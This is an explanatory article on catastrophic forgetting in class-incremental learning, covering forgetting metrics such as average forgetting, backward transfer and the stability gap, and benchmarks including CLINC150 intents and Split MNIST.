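# Testing whether a classifier forgets earlier classes: measures, benchmarks and synthetic data

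## What does it mean for a classifier to forget earlier classes?

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, for example photographs by the animal they show or customers' messages by what the customer wants. Most classifiers of images and text are now neural networks. A network learns from labelled examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. Normally it trains on examples of every class in the same run. In class-incremental learning, the classes arrive in successive groups and the network trains on each group as it comes. Afterwards, it must choose among all the classes seen so far without being told which group an item belongs to. Each group, together with its training data, is called a task.

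Networks that learn this way tend to lose their earlier classes as they learn later ones. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when training on later tasks causes a large loss of performance on earlier ones. Forgetting makes it expensive for a company to add classes to a working classifier. The company usually can't train it on the new classes alone, and van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, report that practitioners tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on all the data instead. Sometimes they can't retrain on all the data. Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning*, give the example of health applications, where the law may forbid keeping patients' data for long.

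### A classifier of customer messages

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, a public dataset for training and testing classifiers that work out what an assistant app's customer wants from one short typed message. It covers 150 classes, called "intents", from moving money between accounts to asking for a joke. For example, the correct class for "is rice ok after 3 days in the refrigerator" is food expiration. Paid crowd workers wrote the messages in the style of real users, and each intent has 100 messages for training and 30 for testing.

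Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023), in *Learn or Recall?*, split the 150 intents into 15 tasks of 10 and trained language models on one task after another. After the first task, the models classified about 98% of the test messages correctly. After the fifteenth, they classified about 10% correctly on messages from all 15 tasks. (For one model, Pythia-410m, the paper gives the final figure as 9.26% in one table and 12.26% in another.) A classifier that got the newest ten intents perfectly right and everything else wrong would score 6.7%, so a score near 10% means that the classifier rarely recognizes the first 140 intents.

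### The parts of the network, and the ways to train it

Such a network has two parts. The larger one turns a message into a list of numbers, 1,024 of them in Pythia-410m. These are the features, the network's internal description of the message. The last layer, the head, turns the features into class scores. It holds one row of weights for each class, multiplies the features by that row and adds up the result, and the class with the highest score is the answer. Masana and colleagues write this as

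o(x) = g(f(x; φ); V)

where x is the input, f computes the features using weights φ, g is the head with weights V, and o(x) is the list of scores. Learning ten more intents means adding ten more rows to V, or 10,240 new weights. The formula also shows where damage can occur: later training can change φ, or V, or both.

Pythia-410m is a pretrained model, meaning that its makers trained it on a large body of general text before anyone trained it on customer messages. Training such a model further on a particular task is called fine-tuning. Sequential fine-tuning, which produced the fall from 98% to 10%, trains the model on each task in turn without any measure against forgetting. Researchers usually treat it as the lower baseline.

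The usual upper baseline is joint training, where a model trains on all the tasks' data together. Larson and colleagues trained BERT, another pretrained language model, on all 150 intents at once, plus an extra class for messages that fit none of them. Its accuracy was 96.9% on messages that fit one of the intents. BERT isn't Pythia, so this is only a rough ceiling for the running case. Still, such high accuracy makes it unlikely that the 10% is due to the intents being too alike to tell apart.

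Most methods against forgetting aim for results between the two baselines. Perhaps the most common is replay, which mixes examples of earlier classes into later training. In *Continual Learning of Natural Language Processing Tasks*, Ke and Liu (2022) distinguish replay that keeps a small store of old training items from replay that uses a second model to generate imitations of them. Generated examples have become popular for text because language models already generate text.

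A linear probe measures forgetting but does not prevent it. The experimenter freezes the network's features and trains a new linear classifier on them, using examples from every task. If the probe does well, the features still separate the old classes, even if the old head no longer classifies them correctly.

### Three scenarios

"Learning in stages" covers several different problems, and early papers often compared results across them. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) sorts these problems into three scenarios by whether the model is told which task each test item belongs to and, if not, whether it has to work that out. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) later tested all three scenarios on the same data.

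In task-incremental learning, the tester tells the model which task each input belongs to. A customer's message would arrive labeled as group 3, and the model would choose among the ten intents in that group. This can make forgetting trivial to avoid, since one could train a separate network for each task.

In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same from task to task while the kind of input changes. The tester doesn't tell the model which task an input comes from, and the model can often manage without knowing. Ke and Liu give the example of judging whether product reviews are positive, negative or neutral, where each task covers a different type of product. They point out that not knowing the product can sometimes matter, because a review saying that a unit "sucks" is negative for most products but positive for a vacuum cleaner.

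In class-incremental learning, each task brings new classes, and the tester doesn't tell the classifier which task an input belongs to, even though the correct answer depends on it. If the tasks together cover 150 intents, for example, a message could express any of them.

van de Ven and colleagues used Split MNIST, a set of handwritten digits cut into five tasks of two digits each. The percentages are test accuracies after all five tasks.

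| Scenario | Is the task supplied at test time? | Possible answers | Sequential fine-tuning | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Yes | The 2 digits of that task | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | No, and the answer does not require it | The same 2 labels in every task | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | No, and the answer depends on it | All 10 digits | 19.9% | 98.2% |

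The result in the bottom row is almost exactly 20%, the score of a network that recognised the last two digits perfectly and never answered with any of the other eight. Joint training, by contrast, loses only a point and a half between the first row and the last, so choosing among ten digits is hardly harder than choosing between two, provided the network sees all ten together.

That last comparison doesn't hold everywhere. On Split CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in ten tasks of ten classes, the accuracy of joint training falls from 78.8% in the task-incremental scenario to 49.8% in the class-incremental one. The accuracy of sequential fine-tuning falls from 61.4% to 7.7%. Part of the drop for fine-tuning must come from the harder question rather than from forgetting.

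Class-incremental learning is so much worse partly because the network never sees classes from different tasks together during training. If it learns to tell 0 from 1 and then 2 from 3, for example, it is never trained to tell 1 from 2. Masana and colleagues call this inter-task confusion. They also describe a task-recency bias, in which the scores of recent classes are too high relative to those of older ones. This bias can arise if training on the fifteenth task scores every message against all 150 intents. The 140 old intents are then always wrong, so each example lowers their scores a little further.

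Protecting old knowledge does not solve either problem. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. When van de Ven and colleagues tested it on Split MNIST, it reached 99.1% accuracy on the task-incremental version, close to joint training, but 20.6% on the class-incremental version, barely better than using no protection.

An experiment on the customer messages shows this even more clearly. In one variant, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410m briefly on the first task and then froze it. They also froze each task's rows of the head as soon as that task was over. Across the 15 tasks, this classifier scored 98.04% when the task was supplied and 19.06% when it was not. Later training could not have damaged the old intents' scores, because it never changed the weights that produce them. The new intents outscored the old ones. When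 the experimenters changed the head so that the sizes of the features and of the rows no longer affected the score, accuracy without the task rose to 75.96%. Whether "forgetting" is the right word for a loss like this depends on what one compares the 19% with.

### How the problem came to light

Neural network researchers in the 1980s knew that new learning would disturb old learning, but they expected the disturbance to be small. According to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many tiny weight changes needed for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks.

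*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this in 1989 with simple arithmetic. They trained a network on 17 sums involving a one, such as 1+1 and 9+1, until it got them all right, and then on 17 sums involving a two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero after fifteen. In an older experiment, human volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, but they forgot the first list gradually. This contrast with human memory led McCloskey and Cohen to choose the word "catastrophic".

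A year later Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks trained on items one after another. He also found that the networks did not get steadily better at telling those items from new ones as they learned, and sometimes got worse. None of the several design variants he tried solved the two problems.

Forgetting is an instance of the more general stability-plasticity dilemma, which Stephen Grossberg described in 1982. A learner has to change to take in new material, but if it changes too easily it overwrites what it already knows. The dilemma is severe for neural networks because they store all their knowledge in one shared set of weights. French stresses that this sharing also lets a network generalise to new inputs, so removing it would not be a solution. The same network can usually learn both the old and the new material if the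 examples are mixed together, so the problem is not that the network is too small.

Researchers in the 1990s tried to make the internal patterns for different items overlap less, or rehearsed old items during new training, which is the origin of replay. In 2013, two groups, led by Rupesh Srivastava and Ian Goodfellow, showed that the deep networks then becoming popular had the same fault. The number of studies has grown rapidly since.

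Researchers had disagreed about how to measure forgetting long before that. McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff used a strict test, which counted an item as forgotten unless every output of the network was within 0.5 of the original answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long the network took to relearn the old items. Relearning was often very quick, even for a network that had failed the strict test completely, so some of the old learning must have survived. According to French, later work found that less of it survives in some cases of catastrophic forgetting, and most discussions came to include both measures.

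### Two ways for a test to go wrong

A classifier's score on earlier classes can fall even if it has forgotten nothing, because it has more classes to choose from. Suppose a tester scores the message classifier on its first ten intents when those are the only ten it has, then scores it on the same messages when it has 150. Some of those messages will resemble one of the 140 new intents and become harder to classify. A jointly trained classifier, which has had no chance to forget anything, would also get some of them wrong. If the tester counts the whole drop in score as forgetting, the result will be too high.

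The opposite error is to miss a loss that did happen, which is easy to do when looking only at average accuracy. van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi point out that a model with 0% on its first task and 100% on its second has the same average as a model with those scores reversed, although the first model may have forgotten its first task and the other never learned its second. If a message classifier lost one intent completely and kept the other 149, its overall accuracy would drop by only two thirds of a percentage point, which looks like noise. A loss can also go unnoticed in a class the model learned badly, because there was little accuracy to lose.

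With real messages, it is often hard to tell which of these errors a test has made, because nobody knows how well the best possible classifier would do on the same 150 intents. An experimenter who generates the test items from a known rule does know this. Below, "synthetic data" means test material whose correct answers are known by construction. It does not include the examples generated for replay, which are training material meant to stop a network from forgetting.

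## How is forgetting calculated, and what do the formulas leave out?

Most published measures of forgetting are calculated from a single table of test accuracies, called the accuracy matrix. Each task has its own held-out test items. Whenever the classifier finishes training on a task, the tester runs it on the test items of every task so far and adds the accuracies as a new row. The entry a(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) proposed the matrix in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, when most papers reported only an average over all tasks.

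Here is an invented example with three tasks. The figures are percentages.

| After training on | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Accuracy on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 80 | – | – |
| Task 2 | 85 | 90 | – |
| Task 3 | 60 | 70 | 90 |

Suppose also that a jointly trained classifier averages 82% on the same test items.

Each column shows the scores on one task over time. In class-incremental learning, the classifier has more classes to choose from in each new row, so even random guessing would score lower each time and look like forgetting.

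### Averages of accuracy

The simplest summary is the final average accuracy, which is the mean of the bottom row. With T tasks,

final average accuracy = [a(T,1) + a(T,2) + … + a(T,T)] / T

In the example, the final average is (60 + 70 + 90) / 3, or 73.3%. When tasks differ in size, Masana and colleagues weight each one by its number of classes. The final average measures how good the classifier is now, but not whether it was ever better. A classifier that scored 60% and 70% on the first two tasks when it learned them, and forgot nothing, would have the same final average.

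Another common summary averages over the stages of training as well. Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, introduced it along with a replay method called iCaRL. There was no agreed way to test class-incremental learning, so they proposed one. The tester puts the classes in a fixed random order, trains the classifier on one batch of classes at a time, and after each batch tests it on all the classes it has seen so far. The result is a curve of accuracies. The mean of that curve is the average incremental accuracy:

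average incremental accuracy = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T) / T

where A_t is the accuracy on all classes seen up to stage t. In the example the three values are 80, 87.5 and 73.3, assuming tasks of equal size, and their mean is 80.3%. The measure is still in wide use. *Scalable Class-Incremental Learning Based on Parametric Neural Collapse*, a 2025 paper, has it as the primary metric.

Average incremental accuracy tends to overstate a classifier's performance, because the first point on the curve comes before there is anything to forget and the early points involve few classes. In *iCaRL*, when the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 photographs arrived in two batches of 50, the method's average incremental accuracy was 68.6%, the same score the network achieved when trained on all the data at once. The equal scores don't show that learning in stages did no harm, because the first is an average of two tests,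 one of which covered only 50 classes. Rebuffi and colleagues concluded that their method still fell short of joint training.

### Four references for a forgetting gap

Neither average isolates the accuracy lost on earlier classes. To measure that loss, the tester needs a forgetting gap, which is a reference accuracy minus the accuracy on earlier classes after later training. Researchers disagree about which reference to use, so "forgetting gap" has no single definition.

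Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, compare each task with its own peak. Their measure, average forgetting, is

average forgetting = the mean, over tasks j = 1 to T−1, of [highest earlier a(i,j) − a(T,j)]

The average leaves out the last task because nothing came after it. In the example, task 1 peaked at 85 and ended at 60, a loss of 25 points. Task 2 fell from 90 to 70, a loss of 20. The average loss is 22.5 points.

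Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had earlier used the accuracy when the task was just learned. Their measure, backward transfer, also has the opposite sign, so that a positive number means later training helped:

backward transfer = the mean, over tasks j = 1 to T−1, of [a(T,j) − a(j,j)]

Task 1 went from 80 to 60 and task 2 from 90 to 70, so backward transfer is −20.

The two measures differ here only because training on task 2 raised the accuracy on task 1 from 80 to 85. Backward transfer leaves out that gain and its later loss, which is why Chaudhry and colleagues preferred the peak. The two numbers are the same apart from the sign unless some task rises above its just-learned accuracy before the last stage, in which case average forgetting is the larger loss. However, test scores vary randomly from one stage to the next, and taking the highest one favors scores that are high by chance, so a classifier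 whose true accuracy never changed would still tend to show a little forgetting.

Papers don't always distinguish the two. In *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) report "average forgetting" and credit it to Chaudhry and colleagues, but their formula subtracts later accuracy from the accuracy measured just after learning. That formula gives 20 for the example, not 22.5.

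Both references depend on how well the classifier first learned each task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network on 20 tasks in turn, each showing handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass over each task's data, the final average accuracy was 53% and backward transfer was −8 points. With five passes, accuracy was 43% and backward transfer was −40. The second network's final accuracy was only 10 points lower, but it had first learned each task much better (roughly 80% against 60%, working back from the published averages), so it had more accuracy to lose. In the same experiment with one pass, elastic weight consolidation had slightly higher final accuracy than the unprotected network (55% against 53%) but worse backward transfer (−19 against −8), so ranking the two by backward transfer alone would put the less accurate one first.

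For this reason Chaudhry and colleagues paired forgetting with a second measure, intransigence, which is the inability to learn a new task. A method that holds the old weights too tightly will forget little and learn little. To measure this, they train a reference model on all the data up to task k and compare the two models on task k:

intransigence on task k = reference model's accuracy on task k − a(k,k)

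The example doesn't include the joint classifier's accuracy on task 3 alone, but if it were 84%, intransigence on task 3 would be 84 − 90, or −6. Chaudhry and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the earlier tasks helped with the new one. In class-incremental learning, a negative value could also result from task-recency bias, which raises the score on the newest items.

A jointly trained classifier can also serve as the reference for forgetting itself. The gap to joint training is usually

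gap to joint training = joint training's average accuracy − final average accuracy

which is 82 − 73.3, or 8.7 points. It has no settled name. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MILES*, call it the "forgetting rate". Efatinasab, Susto and colleagues (2025), in *ProDER*, who train classifiers to recognize faults in electricity grids, call it simply the "gap" and describe it as a measure of "forgetting and inefficiency in knowledge retention". The broader description seems more accurate, because the gap also includes anything the classifier never managed to learn.

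The 8.7 figure is much smaller than the others mostly because this formula also averages over the newest task. If the joint classifier scored 82% on each of the three tasks, the classifier trained in stages would be 22 points behind on task 1 and 12 behind on task 2, but 8 ahead on task 3. Its lead on the newest classes offsets part of the loss on the older ones. On the two earlier tasks alone, the average gap would be 17 points.

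Using joint training as the reference for every row of the matrix also takes a lot of compute, because each row needs a new training run. Masana and colleagues retrain at each stage on all the data seen so far, which gives a fair comparison for each stage. Many papers report only the gap to joint training after the final stage.

The choice between a final gap and an average over stages can change which method looks best. Jiang and colleagues compared their own method, MILES, with TUNA on CIFAR-100 split into 50 tasks. MILES had the higher average incremental accuracy, 91.90% against 91.08%. But it had the larger final gap to joint training, 6.03 points against 4.17, so TUNA was more accurate at the end.

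Finally, a tester can compare accuracy on the earlier classes with accuracy on the newest ones. In the example, the classifier scores 90% on task 3 and averages 65% on tasks 1 and 2, a gap of 25 points. This comparison needs only the bottom row of the matrix, so a tester can make it even if nobody kept the classifier's training history. It is a good way to detect a bias toward recent classes. Rebuffi and colleagues tabulated which class a network predicted for each true class, and found that after sequential fine-tuning every prediction was a class from the last batch. When they froze the network's features after the first batch, the predictions leaned toward classes from the first batch.

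But performance on the newest classes is a poor substitute for the classifier's earlier performance on the old ones. If the newest classes are easier, a gap between new and old will appear without any forgetting, and if the classifier has hardly learned the newest classes, the gap will be small however much it has forgotten.

| Measure | Result in the example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Final average accuracy | 73.3% | How accurate is the classifier now? |
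| Average incremental accuracy | 80.3% | How accurate was it on average across the stages? |
| Average forgetting | 22.5 points | How far have earlier tasks fallen from their best? |
| Backward transfer | −20 points | How has accuracy on earlier tasks changed since the classifier learned them? |
| Gap to joint training | 8.7 points | How much accuracy did learning in stages cost over all classes? |
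| Gap between old and new classes | 25 points | How much worse is the classifier on earlier classes than on the newest? |

So a paper could report this classifier's forgetting as anywhere from 8.7 to 25 points without an arithmetic error. These figures all measure the classifier's final answers. A linear probe, which tests only the features, could give a different figure.

### Drops between the tests

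Each row of the accuracy matrix records accuracy at the end of a task. If accuracy on the old classes collapses during training and recovers before the next test, the matrix won't show it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggested adding rows by testing more often. De Lange and colleagues tested after every weight update.

Their main experiments used replay, in which each update combined a batch of new items with an equally large batch from a memory of old ones. The largest of their class-incremental benchmarks, Split-MiniImagenet, has 100 classes of photographs, divided into 20 tasks of five classes each. The memory held 10,000 images, a fifth of the training set, and each task took about 200 updates. De Lange and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest final average accuracy, to see replay at its best, and averaged the results over five runs.

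To capture the worst moments they defined an average minimum accuracy. For each earlier task, it takes the lowest accuracy at any test since the classifier finished learning that task:

average minimum accuracy = the mean, over earlier tasks j, of [lowest accuracy on task j since learning it]

On Split-MiniImagenet, the final average accuracy was 32.9%, and the average minimum accuracy was 0.5%. At some point after learning a typical task, the classifier got almost none of that task's items right, but it had regained much of the lost accuracy by the end. The curves show that accuracy fell sharply just after the switch to a new task, then partly recovered. De Lange and colleagues named this pattern the stability gap.

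How much forgetting a tester sees depends on how often they test. On Split MNIST, where a task took about 500 updates, the average minimum accuracy was 73.0% with a test after every update and 91.3% with a test after every hundred, so the less frequent tests missed 18 points of the worst loss. On Split-CIFAR10, which has ten classes of small photographs, accuracy on every earlier task fell to zero at some point, but in two of the five runs, testing after every hundred updates missed the fall on the fourth task. Test frequency mattered less on Split-MiniImagenet, where the average minimum was still only 3.6% with a test every thousand updates.

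Their explanation starts from how replay works. Each update is a compromise between two pulls on the weights, one from the new items and one from the old items in memory. When a new task begins, the network already fits the old items well, so they exert almost no pull. The first few updates therefore mostly follow the new items and make the network worse on the old ones. As its errors on the old items grow, their pull grows too, and the network relearns them. The researchers' measurements of this pull on Split MNIST fit this account. If it is right, replay preserves old classes partly by reteaching them after the network has forgotten them.

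The drop also gets deeper when consecutive tasks are less alike. De Lange and colleagues trained a network on three tasks that used the same handwritten digits at different rotations. As they increased the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, the average minimum accuracy fell by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%. The final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, so testing only at the end of each task would have shown a much smaller effect.

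A larger memory apparently doesn't solve the problem by itself. On Split MNIST, the drop became smaller but did not disappear when the memory kept every item the network had ever seen. De Lange and colleagues also found stability gaps with elastic weight consolidation and with a method that trains the network to reproduce its own earlier outputs. They did not test methods that reserve a fixed part of the network for each task. A method that allows no change in performance on old tasks can't have a stability gap.

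Whether these drops matter in practice depends on how people use the classifier. If a company trains a copy privately and releases it only after training, its customers never encounter them. In a system that keeps learning while in service, the drops are real failures, and De Lange and colleagues warn that someone who controls the incoming data could cause them deliberately. The drops matter for research in either case, because a method that retains its old classes throughout training can produce the same accuracy matrix as one that loses and relearns them.

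Testing after every update is slow, but it doesn't require the whole test set. On Split MNIST, the average minimum accuracy was 73.0% when measured on 1,000 random test items per task and 72.3% when measured on all of them.

### Unequal losses among classes

Each entry in the matrix is an average over the classes in a task. If task 1 in the example had ten classes, its final accuracy of 60% could mean 60% accuracy in every class, or 100% in six classes and 0% in the other four.

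Replay might seem to prevent such extremes if the memory stores the same number of examples of every class. An earlier study had found that some classes still suffered far more than others, but it used only one class order and one memory size. In May 2026, Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, checked whether this happens in general. They scored each class separately:

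forgetting of a class = (accuracy when first learned − accuracy now) / accuracy when first learned

A value of 1 means that the classifier has lost the class completely, and a negative value means that it has improved on it. Because of the division, the same loss in points gives a higher value for a class that started lower. A fall from 80% to 60% gives 0.25, and a fall from 90% to 70% gives 0.22.

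The experiments used two collections of photographs, CIFAR-100 and the harder Tiny-ImageNet. Each stage of training introduced 10%, 20% or 50% of the classes, and the memory kept 8%, 20% or 40% of the training images of every class. The experimenters also varied the order of the classes and the random seed. They couldn't run every combination, so they sampled 1,200 training stages, each the second or third in its sequence. The sample had equal numbers from each combination of stage, class share and memory share.

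They summarized the inequality in two ways. The Forgetting Range is the forgetting of the most forgotten class minus that of the least forgotten one. The Forgetting Half-Gap is the difference between the average forgetting of the more forgotten half of the old classes and that of the less forgotten half. Both would be zero if all the old classes were forgotten equally.

| Dataset and stage | Mean Forgetting Range | Mean Forgetting Half-Gap |
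|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, second stage | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100, third stage | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, second stage | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, third stage | 0.71 | 0.27 |

On average, the share of original accuracy lost was 59 to 71 percentage points larger for the worst-affected class than for the least affected class. In 12% of the stages, accuracy on the least affected class was slightly higher than when the classifier first learned it, even though accuracy on another class had fallen sharply. The two halves differed by about a quarter, so the inequality isn't confined to a few outliers.

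Some of the Range must be noise. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so a measured accuracy of 50% has a standard error of five points. With dozens of classes, the highest and lowest scores would lie some distance apart even if training had hurt every class equally. Noise also inflates the Half-Gap somewhat, because the classes are sorted by their measured losses, although the Half-Gap doesn't depend on just two extreme classes.

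However, noise can't be the main explanation, because Tamajo and colleagues could predict which classes would be forgotten most without looking at the test images. During training, they compared the pull of a class's stored images on the network's last layer with the pull that its full set of training images would have had. The more the difference worked against the class, the more the classifier tended to forget it. The rank correlation between this difference and the eventual forgetting (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.86 to 0.88 on CIFAR-100 and 0.56 to 0.68 on Tiny-ImageNet. Adding two other measures of interference, from the new classes and from the stored images of the other old classes, raised the Tiny-ImageNet correlation to between 0.72 and 0.77.

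Before training, an old class's similarity to the new classes only weakly predicted how much it would be forgotten in later stages, with an average rank correlation of 0.25 at the third stage on Tiny-ImageNet. An earlier proposal was that the old classes most similar to the new ones are forgotten most.

The new classes do seem to affect how well an old class's stored images substitute for its full training set. Tamajo and colleagues repeated some training stages with different sets of new classes, keeping the stored images, starting weights and random seed the same. The stored images tended to be a worse substitute in the runs where the new classes interfered more with the old class. If this pattern holds, the classes most at risk depend partly on what the classifier learns next, and a tester can't identify them all from a single class order.

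## How much of a measured drop is forgetting?

The usual formula for average forgetting gives a positive score even to a classifier that guesses at random and so has nothing to forget. *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (Michel, Chierchia and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with five tasks of two classes each. The classifier's accuracy is 50% after the first task, when it chooses between two classes, and 25% after the second, when it chooses among four. After the remaining tasks, its accuracy falls to 16.7%, 12.5% and 10%.

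Average forgetting subtracts the final accuracy on each earlier task from its peak. The guesser's peak always comes just after a task arrives, so it loses 40 points on task 1 (50 − 10), 15 on task 2 (25 − 10), 6.7 on task 3 and 2.5 on task 4. The mean of the four losses is 16.04 points. For T tasks of n classes each, the general result is

guesser's average forgetting = [T/(T−1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T−1)) − 1] / (nT)

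All of this "forgetting" comes from the growing number of classes, and its size depends on the benchmark. The formula gives only 2.1 points for ten tasks of ten classes, and 1.7 for the customer messages, which are split into fifteen tasks of ten intents. Worse odds of guessing right therefore explain almost none of the drop from 98% to 10% on those messages. However, a real classifier can lose much more accuracy than a guesser when classes are added, because it had more to lose.

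### Dividing by chance

Michel and colleagues correct for the number of classes by dividing a classifier's score by the guesser's score at the same stage. They then scale the result so that the highest possible value is 100%. With tasks of equal size, this works out as

rescaled accuracy after task k = average accuracy × k/T

rescaled forgetting after task k = average forgetting × [(H_T − 1)(k − 1)] / [(H_k − 1)(T − 1)]

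where H_k is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. In the example, the guesser now has a rescaled accuracy of 10% at every stage, and a rescaled forgetting of 16.04 points at every stage from the second on.

Rescaling makes the curves easier to read. On Tiny ImageNet, split into 100 tasks of two classes each, the ordinary accuracy of every method fell throughout training, so the curves looked much alike. Rescaled accuracy stopped rising around task 25 for a method that trains only on a small balanced store of images, and around task 65 for ordinary replay. After those points, the methods lost accuracy about as fast as random guessing would.

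Dividing by chance doesn't work well for measuring how much a classifier has forgotten, though. After the last task both scaling factors equal 1, so the correction doesn't change the final figures, and the guesser's final forgetting is still 16.04 points.

A flat curve is also ambiguous, as Michel and colleagues acknowledge. If a classifier learns each new task perfectly but forgets all the earlier ones, its accuracy after task k is 1/k, so its rescaled accuracy stays at 1/T, as flat as the guesser's. The curve can also rise despite a large loss. If accuracy fell from 99% on two digits to 50% on ten, the rescaled figure would rise from 19.8% to 50%, even though a jointly trained network gets about 98% of the ten digits right.

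Chance accuracy doesn't measure how much harder a particular problem becomes as classes are added. In the experiments by van de Ven and colleagues, chance fell by 40 points between two digits and ten, but the accuracy of joint training fell by only 1.5. On CIFAR-100, chance fell by just nine points between ten classes and a hundred, but joint training lost 29. No rule based on chance alone fits both results. *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (2020) points out that, in general, the drop in accuracy varies with both the classifier and the data.

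*Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (2017) derives a formula for how accuracy falls as classes are added. Suppose that, for a given message, the correct intent outscores a randomly chosen wrong one with probability u. With k intents, it outscores all k − 1 wrong ones with probability u^(k−1), and expected accuracy is the average of u^(k−1) over all messages. The paper also gives a way to estimate the spread of u from a smaller set of classes. Random guessing is the special case where u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives an accuracy of 1/k. If u were 0.999 for every message, accuracy would fall from 99% with ten intents to about 86% with 150, a loss of 13 points with no forgetting.

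The derivation assumes that the classes are a random sample from a larger population and the classifier learns to score each class independently of the rest. A neural network trained in stages breaks the second assumption, since training on new classes changes its scores for the old ones. The formula is therefore better for estimating how well a classifier would perform without forgetting than for describing how a real one performs.

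In their survey, Masana and colleagues used average accuracy as the main measure because the forgetting measure wrongly includes the effect of having more classes to choose from. Average accuracy also falls as classes accumulate, but it allows a fair comparison because all the methods face the same classes at any given stage. It doesn't show how much of the fall is due to forgetting.

### Keeping the set of classes fixed

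Another solution is to keep asking the classifier the same question. Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, test the classifier on all the classes from the first k tasks and ignore its scores for any class that came later. For the customer messages, a tester could take the first 20 intents and, at every later stage, count whichever of those 20 scores highest as the answer. The number of options stays at 20, so it can't cause a drop. If b(t,k) is the accuracy on this fixed set after task t, then

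cumulative forgetting of the first k tasks = highest b(i,k) at any stage i so far − b(t,k)

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues measured both classic and cumulative forgetting for a replay method on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks. After each task, the method retrained the head on equal numbers of stored images from every class to remove the bias toward recent classes. With 20 stored images per class, average forgetting was 28.8 points by the classic formula, but average cumulative forgetting was 0.4. With five images per class, the figures were 69.5 and 1.6. They concluded that forgetting isn't the main cause of the fall in accuracy in class-incremental learning.

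That conclusion is probably too strong. With five stored images per class, the method's final accuracy was 19.1%, against 66.8% when it could store every image. Cumulative forgetting of 1.6 points explains very little of this 47.7-point gap. Part of the reason is that the classifier can't be tested on the first 20 intents until it has learned the second ten, and by then it may already have lost much of the first ten. That early loss lowers the reference score, so it isn't counted as forgetting of the 20. Ignoring the later classes' scores also hides every case where the classifier mistakes an old item for a new class, such as when a customer gets the wrong answer because a message about a money transfer was assigned to a new intent.

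### Boundaries that the classifier never learned

Some of the measured drop comes from distinctions the network never learned. If a network learns to tell cats from dogs, then rabbits from ducks, and later confuses cats with dogs, it has forgotten something. But if it confuses cats with rabbits, the cause may be the inter-task confusion described earlier. Khademi Nori and Kim (2024), in *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*, call this task confusion and argue that "forgetting" is the wrong word, because the network never learned the boundary.

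They make the distinction precise by treating an N-class classifier as a collection of two-way classifiers, one for each pair of classes, so the total error is a sum over pairs. Forgetting is a rise in the error on pairs within an earlier task after training on a later one. Task confusion is error on pairs that span two tasks, which training in stages never minimises directly. When there are many tasks, most pairs span two of them. The 150 intents form 11,175 pairs, of which only 675 lie within one of the fifteen tasks and the other 94% span two.

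Khademi Nori and Kim also prove that a classifier that minimises only the within-task errors, and so prevents forgetting as well as possible, is still not the best classifier overall. They call this the Infeasibility Theorem. The proof assumes that the within-task error and the total error have different minimums, which is close to assuming the result. The framework is more useful for giving a tester two quantities to measure separately than for this theorem.

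One way to separate forgetting from a failure to learn the boundaries between tasks is to test the same classifier with and without telling it the task. Masana and colleagues did this with Learning without Forgetting, a method that trains the network to reproduce its own earlier outputs. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, average accuracy with the task supplied was 72.0% after two tasks and 76.6% after ten, so there was little sign of forgetting within tasks. Without the task, accuracy after ten tasks was 30.2%. Unlearned boundaries don't explain all of this 46-point gap, because choosing among all 100 classes is also harder than choosing among the classes of one task. Joint training lost 29 points without the task in experiments by van de Ven and colleagues. If that loss is a fair measure of the added difficulty, about 17 points are left for unlearned boundaries, though this is a rough estimate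 because the two studies used different networks.

The same distinction applies to the frozen classifier of customer messages, which scored 98.04% with the task supplied and 19.06% without it. It had kept its within-task boundaries, so by Khademi Nori and Kim's definition it had forgotten almost nothing. Ordinary forgetting figures can't distinguish this kind of loss from forgetting in that sense. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) reports 99.5 points of forgetting for elastic weight consolidation on Split MNIST when the network had to choose among all ten digits, although the same method had nearly matched joint training in van de Ven and colleagues' task-incremental version.

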